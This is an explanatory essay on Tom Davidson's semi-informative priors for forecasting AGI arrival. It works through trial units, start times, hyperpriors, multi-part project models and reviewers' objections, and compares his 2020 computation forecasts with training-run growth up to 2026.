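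Davidson has a good answer to the first suggestion. Experts think AGI is possible and a large scientific field is trying to build it. Neither was true of the ancient ambitions for most of history, so he would give them a lower starting probability and put more weight on their being impossible. This answer is less convincing for flying to the Moon, which also looked absurd until rockets existed. Davidson's descriptions of his own classes rely on words like "ambitious" and "serious", and he concedes that his judgements might not change if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet.

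Some datasets avoid part of the problem by addressing a narrower question. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* looked for technologies that jumped ahead of their trend and found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. This supports a low probability of success in a field's first few years, when AGI would have required an enormous jump. The data can't supply the first-trial probability, because they measure the size of advances and not the time it takes to reach a goal.

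Laplace's rule doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a reference class, since it in effect puts AGI in the class of everything that could either happen or not. Using several imperfect classes is better, as long as their errors differ. If they all overstate the chance of success because people remember the projects that worked, averaging them won't correct the error.

Better data would help more than another reference class. The most useful list would contain the goals that scientific fields announced in advance, including those later abandoned. With one virtual success, a forecaster could set the first-trial probability from the share of goals achieved within a century, without knowing precise completion times. A share of 50% would give a probability of about 1/100, 25% about 1/300, and 9% about 1/1000.

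## Measuring effort in years, researchers or computation

If each calendar year is one trial, 2019 counts the same as 1957. Yet Davidson supposes that about ten people worked in AI in 1956, and about 22,400 AI researchers published work in 2019. Computation became roughly 100 billion times cheaper over the same period. The isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment receives figures on both researchers and computation every year, so a forecast that uses only the date ignores part of what that person knows.

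Davidson therefore repeats the forecast with two other kinds of trial. One is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years devoted to AI, and the other is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. The update rule stays the same, but the numbers of past failures and future trials change. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation, though the 15% also reflects a later start time.

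### Why a trial is a 1% rise

The simplest way to count effort would be to treat every researcher-year as a trial. Davidson rejects this because, in a growing field, the estimated chance of success would stop falling despite continued failure. If total researcher-years rise by 11% a year, each year adds about a tenth of the new total. After a long run of failures, the chance of success in the next year would therefore settle at about 10% and stay there, even after 1,000 years without AGI.

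The 1% unit fits a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Then:

yearly rise in A = δ × L × A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and φ sets how the existing stock of knowledge affects new work. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over all the years so far gives:

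A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) × δ × R

If φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. For example, if φ is 0.5, A is proportional to R², so a 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%, whether R is a thousand or a million.

The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from the 20th century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology's percentage growth rate stayed roughly constant. If φ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would have doubled that growth rate.

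The model connects effort to the level of technology, A, but the forecaster still has to connect A to AGI. Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If he had assumed this for equal absolute steps in A instead, each 1% rise would be more likely to succeed than the one before, and he doesn't think impressive breakthroughs have become more frequent in that way. His uncertainty about the required effort also spans several orders of magnitude, which suits a percentage scale. These judgements are reasonable, but the economic data don't test them.

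This unit treats 1,000 researchers working for a year as equal to ten working for a century, although some research needs time as well as people. With this unit, a field that grows at a constant rate has the same number of trials every year, but trials become rarer once the number of researchers stops growing. If that number grew by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stayed constant, Davidson's central inputs would give a 51% chance that AGI had not arrived after 10,000 years of effort, compared with 3% if trials are calendar years.

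### Carrying over the starting probability

To measure effort in researcher-years, Davidson converts the first-trial probability he already has, 1/300 a year, rather than collecting data on how many researcher-years ambitious projects take. That figure came from fields whose workforces were also growing, and he assumes they typically grew by 4.3% a year, the average for the effective number of researchers in the US from 1930 to 2014. He chooses the new first-trial probability so that the forecast would be the same in either unit if AI research had grown at that rate. The median of 299 years then becomes 299 years of 4.3% growth, or about 18 doublings of total researcher-years.

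AI research has grown faster than 4.3% a year. Davidson prefers a figure of about 11%, the average annual growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years in the *AI Index 2019*. A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% rises as a year of 4.3% growth, so the 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 typical years and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

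| Growth of AI research | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 7.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 7% | 11% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 11% | 13% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 16% | 15% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 21% | 16% | 11% | 5.3% |

Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, so the forecast rises more slowly than the growth rate. If the growth rate has been constant since 1956, the forecast can't exceed 20%, however high that rate is.

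Both growth rates are uncertain. The number of papers is an imperfect measure of the number of researchers, and growth estimates from Davidson's other sources range from 3% a year, for AI publications in the decade to 2019, to 21%, for attendance at the largest conferences between 2011 and 2018. The 4.3% is for American research as a whole, but the relevant rate is that of the fields behind the 1/300 estimate, which he did not measure. Young fields with an ambitious goal start small and probably grow faster than research in general. With a typical rate of 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, the forecast falls to 5.1%, so 8% is probably somewhat too high.

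### When to start counting

The forecaster also has to decide when to start counting failures. Davidson defines the start time as a date before which the absence of AGI gives very little information about the chance of success afterwards. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 for several start times, with each calendar year counted as a trial.

| Start time | Reason for choosing it | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
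|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth meeting | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

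Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failures. Failures lower the forecast most for people who expected quick success, so the later start raises it by half for someone whose initial probability was 1/50 and barely changes it for someone who started at 1/1,000.

The last row of the table is misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age as much chance of producing AGI as a year today. Davidson corrects this by weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, which he measures by growth in French GDP per head. With the average weight for 1956 to 2020 set at one, the almost 7,000 years before 1956 count as 168 trials by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by technological progress. The forecast for 2036 is then about 3% under all three weightings if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and only 5% to 7% if it is Laplace's 1/2.

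With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts with a probability of 1/300 and counts 139 failures before 1956 makes the same forecasts as one who starts in 1956 with a probability of 1/439. Someone unsure whether to include earlier centuries can therefore keep 1956 as the start date and lower the starting probability a little.

The start time matters more when trials are researcher-years, because AI research has grown fast and there are more failures to discard. Starting in 2000 raises the central estimate from 8% to 10%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth, it raises the forecast from 15% to 25%. Using half a virtual success lowers the 8% and 15% estimates to 6% and 9% if the count starts in 1956.

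### Computation as the unit

Researchers usually measure the computation used to develop an AI system in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Davidson would have liked to count all the computation AI researchers have ever used, but he tracks the largest amount used for a single system because it is easier to measure and forecast. He uses the same growth model, replacing the number of researchers with the rise in this amount. This is in effect the hypothesis that bigger training runs drive progress.

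The count has to start above zero, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. Davidson starts from the amount of computation that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020, computation had become 11 orders of magnitude cheaper, and the cost of the largest run had risen from $1 to about $4.6 million. That run trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Together, the lower price and higher spending increased the computation used in the largest run by about 17.7 orders of magnitude without producing AGI.

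To carry over the first-trial probability, he needs to know how many doublings of computation are worth one doubling of researcher-years. An OpenAI study found that over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44. That is about 5.5 doublings. Total researcher-years doubled about once in that time if they grew by 11% a year, so he uses an exchange rate of 5. The median of 18 doublings of researcher-years becomes about 91 doublings of computation, or 27.3 orders of magnitude. If the largest run grows by d further orders of magnitude, then:

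chance of AGI during that growth = d / (27.3 + 17.7 + d)

Davidson expected computation to become another 100 times cheaper by 2036. He assumed that the largest training run would by then cost $100 million in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive case. At the lower price of computation, these runs would use 3.3 and 6.3 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3, respectively.

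| Doublings of computation worth one doubling of researcher-years | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

Each factor of ten in computation adds only about two percentage points at the central exchange rate, so the forecast depends more on the exchange rate than on future spending. The central rate comes from a single test and counts only gains in efficiency, although researchers also contribute in other ways, such as inventing new designs. Davidson acknowledges that his prior does not strictly allow such evidence about AI research. The aggressive case also relies on some of that evidence, since companies would spend $100 billion on a training run only if earlier systems had been promising and profitable.

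### Brains and evolution

Davidson also sets the first-trial probability for computation using estimates of how much computation biology needed to produce human intelligence. His colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a computer would need about 10^15 operations a second to match the brain at cognitive tasks. For the 2020 draft report on transformative AI, Cotra had estimated the total computation done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution.

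| Biological quantity | Operations | Assumption about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Running a brain for two weeks | 10^21 | Impossible with less, since developers need time to find and fix faults |
| A human brain up to the age of 30 | 10^24 | 50% likely by this point |
| Animal nervous systems throughout evolution | 10^41 | 50% likely by this point |

He combines these into two models. The *lifetime* model starts counting in 1956 and puts the median at 10^24 operations. It gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036 in the conservative case and 16% in the aggressive one. The *evolutionary* model starts counting only at 10^21 operations and puts the median at 10^41. Its estimates are higher, at 13% and 22%, although it assumes that AGI is far harder. GPT-3 was only about 2.5 orders of magnitude past that model's starting point, so there are very few failures to lower its estimates. Under the lifetime model,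 AGI was expected by about 2020, so its absence lowers those estimates more.

The late start also makes the evolutionary model insensitive to the size of the biological estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives the figure for evolution as 10^45 operations rather than 10^41. With that median, the evolutionary model gives 11% and 19%, only slightly less than before, even though the estimate is 10,000 times larger.

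Davidson averages four methods, which are the two models, the exchange-rate method and a distribution that spreads belief evenly across orders of magnitude. This gives 11% in the conservative case and 20% in the aggressive case, and his central figure is 15%. Two of the four methods start at 10^21 operations, so half the weight is on a late start. With a start in 1956, the central figure would have been about 12%.

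### The forecasts of 2020 against events

Training runs surpassed Davidson's conservative case for 2036 after about five years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 cost $490 million to train and used about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most computation of any run for which it has an estimate.

| | Cost | Operations | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million | 3 × 10^23 | 0 |
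| Grok 4, 2025 | $490 million | 5 × 10^26 | 3.2 |
| Conservative case for 2036 | $100 million | 7 × 10^26 | 3.3 |
| Aggressive case for 2036 | $100 billion | 7 × 10^29 | 6.3 |

Davidson called the $100 million figure conservative because spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. He used $1 billion in his final central estimate. Published estimates suggest that no run had cost that much by mid-2026. Poleg charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier* and puts the record cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

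According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, and the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. If the computation used in the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the aggressive level for 2036 around the end of 2029.

Epoch AI expects the trend to hold until 2030, but there are reasons to expect a slowdown eventually. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit the leading developers will reach around 2027. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5 times a year. The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger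 share of the supply, and Epoch AI points out that this can't continue indefinitely.

Suppose that the largest run grows fivefold a year until 2030 and afterwards only as fast as chips become cheaper, which Epoch AI puts at 1.49 times a year. By 2036 it would be about 7.4 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. The formula then gives a 14% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, compared with the 9.5% that Davidson got by averaging his two cases. The evolutionary model would give 25% instead of 17%. A forecaster who had known in 2020 how fast the runs would grow would therefore have raised either estimate by about half.

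Much of that growth has already happened. On the same assumptions, the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses about 4.3 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3, and Astral Codex Ten still regards AGI as not yet invented. If AGI has not been invented, the chance that it arrives in the remaining nine years before 2036 is about 6% under the exchange-rate method, 11% under the evolutionary model and 2.4% with calendar years. These figures are lower than those for 2020 mainly because fewer trials are left before 2036, and the failed trials since then lower them only slightly.

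The lifetime model shows how little a missed target changes the forecasts these rules give. The model gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time an AI system took as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Grok 4 took about 500 times that much. But the distribution has such a long tail that the model had put the chance of AGI at about 49% by GPT-3 and only 53% by Grok 4, so AGI's absence is hardly surprising under the model.

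Algorithms also improved faster than forecasters expected. Cotra used the same ImageNet result as Davidson and, being cautious about whether it would carry over, assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten puts the actual rate at about threefold a year, because ImageNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the gains. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold Cotra had forecast.

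Faster algorithmic progress brings Cotra's date for AGI closer, but it *lowers* the probability given by Davidson's exchange-rate method. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles about 11 times in seven years instead of 5.5. If researcher-years still doubled once in that time, one doubling of them is worth about 11 doublings of computation, so each doubling of computation counts for less. With an exchange rate of 10, the method gives only a 9% chance of AGI by 2036, even with the faster growth in training runs. This is a weakness of the method, since better algorithms ought to bring AGI closer. Davidson's rules count researchers and computation but not what they achieve, so algorithmic gains only reduce the weight given to computation.

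The size of the largest training run has also become a worse measure of effort. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, although its total spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. On Davidson's definition, a run that sets no record adds no trials. The broader measure Davidson wanted is now easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a dataset on how much computation five leading developers use for research, training and running their models.

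Davidson also suggested defining a trial as a 1% rise in a combination of labour and computation. Cost data offer a rough way to weight the two. Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models, and hardware for 47% to 67%. If developers spend efficiently, those shares roughly reflect how much each input contributes.

Researchers and computation are getting harder to separate as inputs because AI systems now do some of the research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was doubling about every month. A count of human researchers does not include this work. Treating the agents as researchers would add many trials, but a forecaster would first have to judge how much research an agent can do. That judgment depends on evidence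 about AI's abilities, which Davidson's prior leaves out.

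## Combining several priors and modelling projects with many parts

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%, 8% or 15%, depending on which of three kinds of trial he uses, and the top of his range for the first-trial probability is ten times the bottom. A forecaster who can't settle on one update rule can weight each by how plausible it seems, then average their forecasts. But the 64 years without AGI are also evidence about the rules, since a rule that implied AGI was likely by 2020 has predicted worse than one that didn't. Taking account of this requires a *hyperprior*, a set of weights over several priors that change with the evidence.

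### Moving weight between rules

Bayes' rule changes the weights on the rules just as it changed the traveller's weights on different chances of rain. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to three rules, with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Each rule uses calendar years as trials and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
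|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

With the 1956 weights, the average forecast for 2036 is 9.5%. With the 2020 weights it is 5.4%, mostly because the rule that began at 1/10 has lost most of its influence.

The failures are counted only once, even though they affect both the estimate within each rule and the weights on the rules. The three rules together amount to one prior on p, and applying Bayes' rule directly to that prior gives the same 5.4%. The forecaster would double count the failures by giving the 1/10 rule a low initial weight because AGI didn't arrive early. Davidson therefore insists that the initial weights be set without regard to the record of failures.

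Updating the weights has little effect if every rule implied a long wait. With equal weight on 1/100 and 1/1,000, updating lowers the forecast only from 5.2% to 4.4%. The effect is larger when a rule that counts calendar years is combined with one that counts computation. Davidson combines his central calendar rule with an aggressive computation rule, which treats one doubling of computation as equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. Updating reduces the computation rule's weight from half to 23% and the combined forecast from 13% to 8.3%. When he combines the calendar rule with the evolutionary model instead, updating raises the forecast slightly, from 13% to 14%. The evolutionary model gains weight because it starts counting so late that it includes few failures.

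### Why the weights can't stay fixed

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. An example with a red button changed his mind. In the example, God has flipped a coin. If it landed heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a pop, and if it landed tails, a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%, halfway between the two. If the first press is silent, the coin probably landed tails, so the weight on heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

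Keeping the weights at 50% also leads to contradictory probabilities. Suppose now that heads gives each press a 50% chance of a pop, and tails means the button never makes a sound. The chance of silence for three presses must be at least 50%, since the button is always silent on tails. But if we keep the weights fixed and take the presses one at a time, each has a 75% chance of silence, and the chance of three silences is 0.75³, or 42%.

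Updating the weights removes the contradiction. The chances of silence become 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Their product is 56%, which equals the 50% from tails plus half of the one-in-eight chance of three silences on heads. Without the update, Alex would be willing to sell a ticket that pays $100 after three silences for $42 and buy the same ticket for $56, losing $14 whatever the button does.

The same error appears in the three-rule forecast for AGI. Averaging the rules' 16-year forecasts with fixed weights gives 9.5%, while averaging their probabilities for each year and then combining the years gives 9.7%. The gap is small, but there is no good way to choose between the two numbers.

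### Allowing for impossibility

A hyperprior can include the possibility that AGI can't be built as another rule, which gives every trial a zero chance of success. If this rule starts with a weight of 20% and Laplace's rule has the other 80%, the 64 failures raise its weight to 94%.

The table shows what happens if it starts at 20% beside less hopeful rules.

| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | AGI by 2036, with no weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036, with 20% | Weight on impossibility in 2020 |
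|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

Raising the first-trial probability beyond a certain point lowers the forecast. With a 20% prior probability that the project is impossible, the forecast for 2036 peaks at 8.2%, when the first-trial probability is about 1/33.

Davidson finds it implausible that 64 years of failure should make anyone two-thirds sure that AGI can't be built. He treats this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. The argument is fair, since people who don't become that pessimistic after 64 years of failure probably never expected success to be as easy as a first-trial probability of 1/10 implies.

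The drop from 4.2% to 3.2% in his central case overstates the effect of allowing for impossibility. He chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 partly because it gives a 25% chance of success in the first century. A forecaster who assigns a 20% probability to impossibility but keeps that 25% chance must raise the first-trial probability to about 1/220, which raises the forecast for 2036 to 4.0%.

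### Projects that need several parts

A project may need several largely unrelated achievements. Davidson's example is the chance that, by 2036, physicists find a unified theory, someone lands on Mars, and someone constructs a building more than a kilometre tall. The natural method is to forecast each achievement separately and multiply the probabilities. AGI might be similar if it requires, say, automating both teaching and driving, or separate breakthroughs in memory and planning.

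In his *conjunctive* model, each part has its own semi-informative prior, and the project succeeds once all the parts are complete. With one virtual success, the chance of completing a single part within n years is n/(N − 1 + n), so the chance of completing k independent parts is:

(n / (N − 1 + n))^k

More parts make a project harder, so a fair comparison requires raising each part's first-trial probability until the whole project has the same chance of success in its first century. To keep that chance at about 25%, the first-trial probability must be 1/300 for a project with one part, 1/100 for each of two parts, and about 1/17 for each of ten parts. The table shows the chance that the project succeeds in a given year if it hasn't succeeded before.

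| Year of effort | One part | Two parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 11 | 0.32% | 0.16% | 0.005% |
| 71 | 0.27% | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| 301 | 0.17% | 0.21% | 0.25% |
| 1,001 | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

With several parts, the yearly chance of finishing the project starts close to zero, because all the parts are unlikely to be finished at once. It rises as parts are completed, peaks after about 70 years with two parts and 95 with ten, and then falls, because such a long wait suggests that some part is very hard. This is more believable than the one-part model, in which AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year.

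Adding parts raises the forecast for 2036 only slightly, from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. It rises because a project with more parts is less likely to succeed in the early decades, and the probability removed from those decades has to be assigned elsewhere in the century.

Davidson also simulated a *sequential* model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order and can finish at most one a year. The yearly chance stays low for longer and rises further afterwards. With ten steps, it exceeds the yearly chance in the one-part model after about 50 years.

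All these models give similar forecasts for 2036 because the forecaster learns only that the project is unfinished, and by 2020 all but one of its parts might be complete. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, thought it gave too little attention to the order of events. He pointed out that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster would have to recalculate the inputs after each one.

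### Knowing which parts are missing

Knowing that particular parts are still missing sharply changes the forecast. Davidson shows this with Laplace's rule, the most optimistic one available. After 64 failures, a single part has a 16/81 chance of completion by 2036. If n independent parts are missing, the chance of completing all of them by then is (16/81)^n.

| Parts known to be missing | All complete by 2036 | All complete by 2120 |
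|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Three missing parts are therefore enough to lower a forecast below 1%, even if it started from the rule that makes AGI look easiest. They lower the longer forecast less, because a century leaves time for all three.

The result depends on the very strong assumption that the parts are independent. Suppose that AGI needed 1,000 parts and that researchers had finished 997 by 2020. The model still gives the last three a 0.8% chance by 2036, because it treats the 997 successes as no evidence about how hard the remaining parts are. If instead the forecaster knew that all 1,000 parts were equally hard, they could infer from the successes that a part takes about 11 years on average, and the chance of finishing the last three by 2036 would be about 46%.

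A shared difficulty can also lower the forecast. If the project only ever had three equally hard parts and none is complete, failures on each part are evidence that the other two are hard too. The chance of finishing all three by 2036 is then about 0.2%. The forecast for the same three missing parts can therefore be 0.2%, 0.8% or 46%, depending on how the parts are related and what else researchers have finished.

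Some forecasters judge the probability of each step directly and multiply the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, break the arrival of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less into ten necessary steps and multiply their probabilities to get 0.4%. Ten steps at 58% each would give that figure, while ten at 75% each would give 5.6%, so modest errors in the same direction can change the answer more than tenfold.

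A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of a project's steps even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. This is hard in practice. If researchers have already solved several difficult problems, the next is probably easier than it looks today, and a forecaster who forgets this gets a product that is too small. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves warn that such products tend to be too low.

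### End-points

The rule's long tail makes it handle limits on computation badly, as it does deadlines. Davidson's example is someone who knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 operations and is 90% sure that it needs fewer than 10^40. Each factor of ten counts as one trial. With one virtual success, 20/(N − 1 + 20) must equal 0.9, so N is about 3.2. That puts 57% of the probability below 10^23 operations and 80% below 10^29, although the forecaster had no reason to favour the low end. Raising the confidence from 90% to 95% makes this worse, increasing the chance of success in the first factor of ten from 31% to 49%.

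A *log-uniform* distribution, which gives each factor of ten the same probability, fits this belief much better. Each of the 20 factors gets 4.5%, so only 13.5% of the probability lies below 10^23. As failures accumulate, the chance of success in the next factor of ten rises from 4.5% for the first to 31% for the last, because each failure rules out part of the range where success could lie. Under the semi-informative rule, it falls from 31% to 4.5%.

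Davidson applies this to AGI by spreading 80% of the probability evenly between 10^21 operations, his estimate for running a brain for two weeks, and 10^41, the estimate for animal evolution, with the other 20% above that. This gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run then costs $100 million and 29% if it costs $100 billion, more than any of his other methods based on computation. However, if a forecaster picks the end-point arbitrarily, the probability of every trial is arbitrary too.

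### The combined forecast

For his final forecast, Davidson builds three hyperpriors, each combining rules based on all three kinds of trial with some weight on impossibility.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start time | 1956 | mostly 1956 | mostly 2000 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
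| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

He rounds these to a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI calculates from the central curve that the chance of AGI reaches 10% around 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

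The ends of the range are extreme because each comes from shifting several inputs in the same direction at once. They are the results of alternative assumptions, and Davidson gives no probability that the right answer lies between them. He set all the initial weights by intuition.

The central forecast depends heavily on the evolutionary model, which starts late and has only 15% of the initial weight but contributes more than a third of the total. Without it, the forecast would be about 5.5%. Using half a virtual success instead of one matters much less, lowering the result by less than a percentage point.

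### What the reviewers objected to

Three reviews by academics accompany the report. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complained that the key assumptions were scattered through the text, so readers had to search for them before deciding how much to change their minds.

Hanson's more serious objection was to the shape of the model's curve, which falls steadily from the start. If the true distribution instead peaks at some later date, the two curves may have similar medians but will differ most in the early years. Davidson's forecast for 2036 is in that early range, so the model would be least reliable where he uses it.

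By a rough check with the conjunctive model, Hanson is right about forecasts made near the start. After ten years of effort, the one-part model gives a 3.2% chance that AGI has arrived and the two-part model gives 0.8%, although their estimates for the first century match. By 2020 the gap had narrowed, with estimates of 4.2% and 5.4%. But the gap is this small only for the curves that Davidson tried, and a lump that began well after 2036 would give a far lower probability.

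The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the precision of the answer, which was 7.3% in the version they reviewed. They thought the decimal place hid how vague the question was and how many of the inputs were subjective choices. They wanted at least a wider range. They also suggested that the evidence might not permit any exact probability, in which case a rational person would have to hold an imprecise one.

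Davidson's range of 1% to 18% describes several people, each with an exact forecast that follows from their own inputs, whereas Hájek and Strasser had in mind a single person whose belief has no exact value.

Halpern also rejected the single number, though he thought 7% or so was probably as reasonable as any other. He compared a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The chance of heads is 1/2 for both, but the forecaster's confidence in that figure differs greatly. A hyperprior represents such differences, but averaging its rules into one forecast loses them. He also suspected that the model left out "unknown unknowns". For example, a government hostile to AI research might come to power, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first.

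In Halpern's coin example, someone who believes the first coin is fair gives ten heads in a row a chance of 1/1,024, while someone with a flat prior on the second coin's bias gives it 1/11. One probability distribution over whole sequences of tosses can therefore represent this difference well. The difference disappears only when the forecaster reports a single figure for the next toss, which is 1/2 in both cases.

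Davidson accepted that combining the rules was a choice that suits people who want to maximise expected value and may not suit others. He defended it as the simplest place to start, because comparing ways of making decisions would have been a much larger project. It would have meant listing people's possible actions and the value of each if AGI came early or late. He also agreed that the report probably misses some considerations and should count as one perspective. When a critic later described all three reviews as strongly negative, he replied that Halpern, Hájek and Strasser had objected to the estimate's precision, without calling it too high or too low.

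### Holding a set of priors

The alternative these reviewers had in mind is to hold a set of probability distributions, which the philosophy paper *Modesty and Precision* calls a *representor*, and to update each one on the evidence without averaging them. If the set covers every first-trial probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with one virtual success, the forecast for AGI by 2036 is the interval from 1.5% to 8.9%.

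The set of priors can't be too wide. Some Bayesians hold that a person with no relevant evidence should have a belief spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that this sometimes makes learning from experience impossible. For example, a beta prior with 9,900 imagined successes and 100 imagined failures starts at 99%, and after 64 real failures it still gives 98.4%. However much evidence arrives, some prior in the set will barely change, so the interval for the next trial never shrinks. If every prior has exactly one imagined success, none gives AGI by 2036 more than a 20% chance after 64 failures, but the lower end of the interval stays at zero.

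A narrower set of priors can be updated on evidence as usual, but its bounds are as hard to justify as a single number, because nobody has a good reason to include 1/1,000 and leave out 1/1,100.

The larger drawback of an interval is that it may not show whether the person should act. Suppose an investment costs $1 million and returns $20 million if AGI arrives by 2036. It is worth making if the chance is above 5%. Davidson's combined forecast of 7.5% is above that threshold, so the investment is worth making. The interval from 1.5% to 8.9% does not settle the decision, because some probabilities in the set are above 5% and others are below it.

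The person therefore needs another rule, and cautious rules can disagree. One is to choose the option whose worst expected result under any member of the set is best. At 1.5% the investment loses about $0.7 million on average, so the person would decline under this rule. Another is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the expected gain missed by choosing wrongly. Investing risks a regret of $0.70 million if the low forecast is right, and declining risks $0.79 million if the high one is, so this rule narrowly favours investing.

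Halpern prefers a version of the regret rule in which each distribution carries a weight that changes with the evidence, like the weights in a hyperprior. In an example from Davidson's reply, investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted distributions say that AGI is far away, and the fifth says that it is near. The expected value of investing is 3/5, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. Under Halpern's rule, the worst regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so the rule favours investing. If the fifth distribution had less than half the weight of the others, the weighted regret of not investing would fall below 1, and the rule would favour not investing.

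Imprecise forecasters can also miss sure gains. Suppose someone offers two tickets, one that costs $4 and pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2036, and one that costs $95 and pays $100 if it doesn't. Buying both guarantees a profit of $1. Anyone with an exact probability will want at least one of them, since the first is worth buying if the probability of AGI by 2036 is above 4%, and the second if it is below 5%. A person whose interval runs from 1.5% to 8.9% can turn down both when they are offered separately, because each has an expected loss at some probabilities in that interval.

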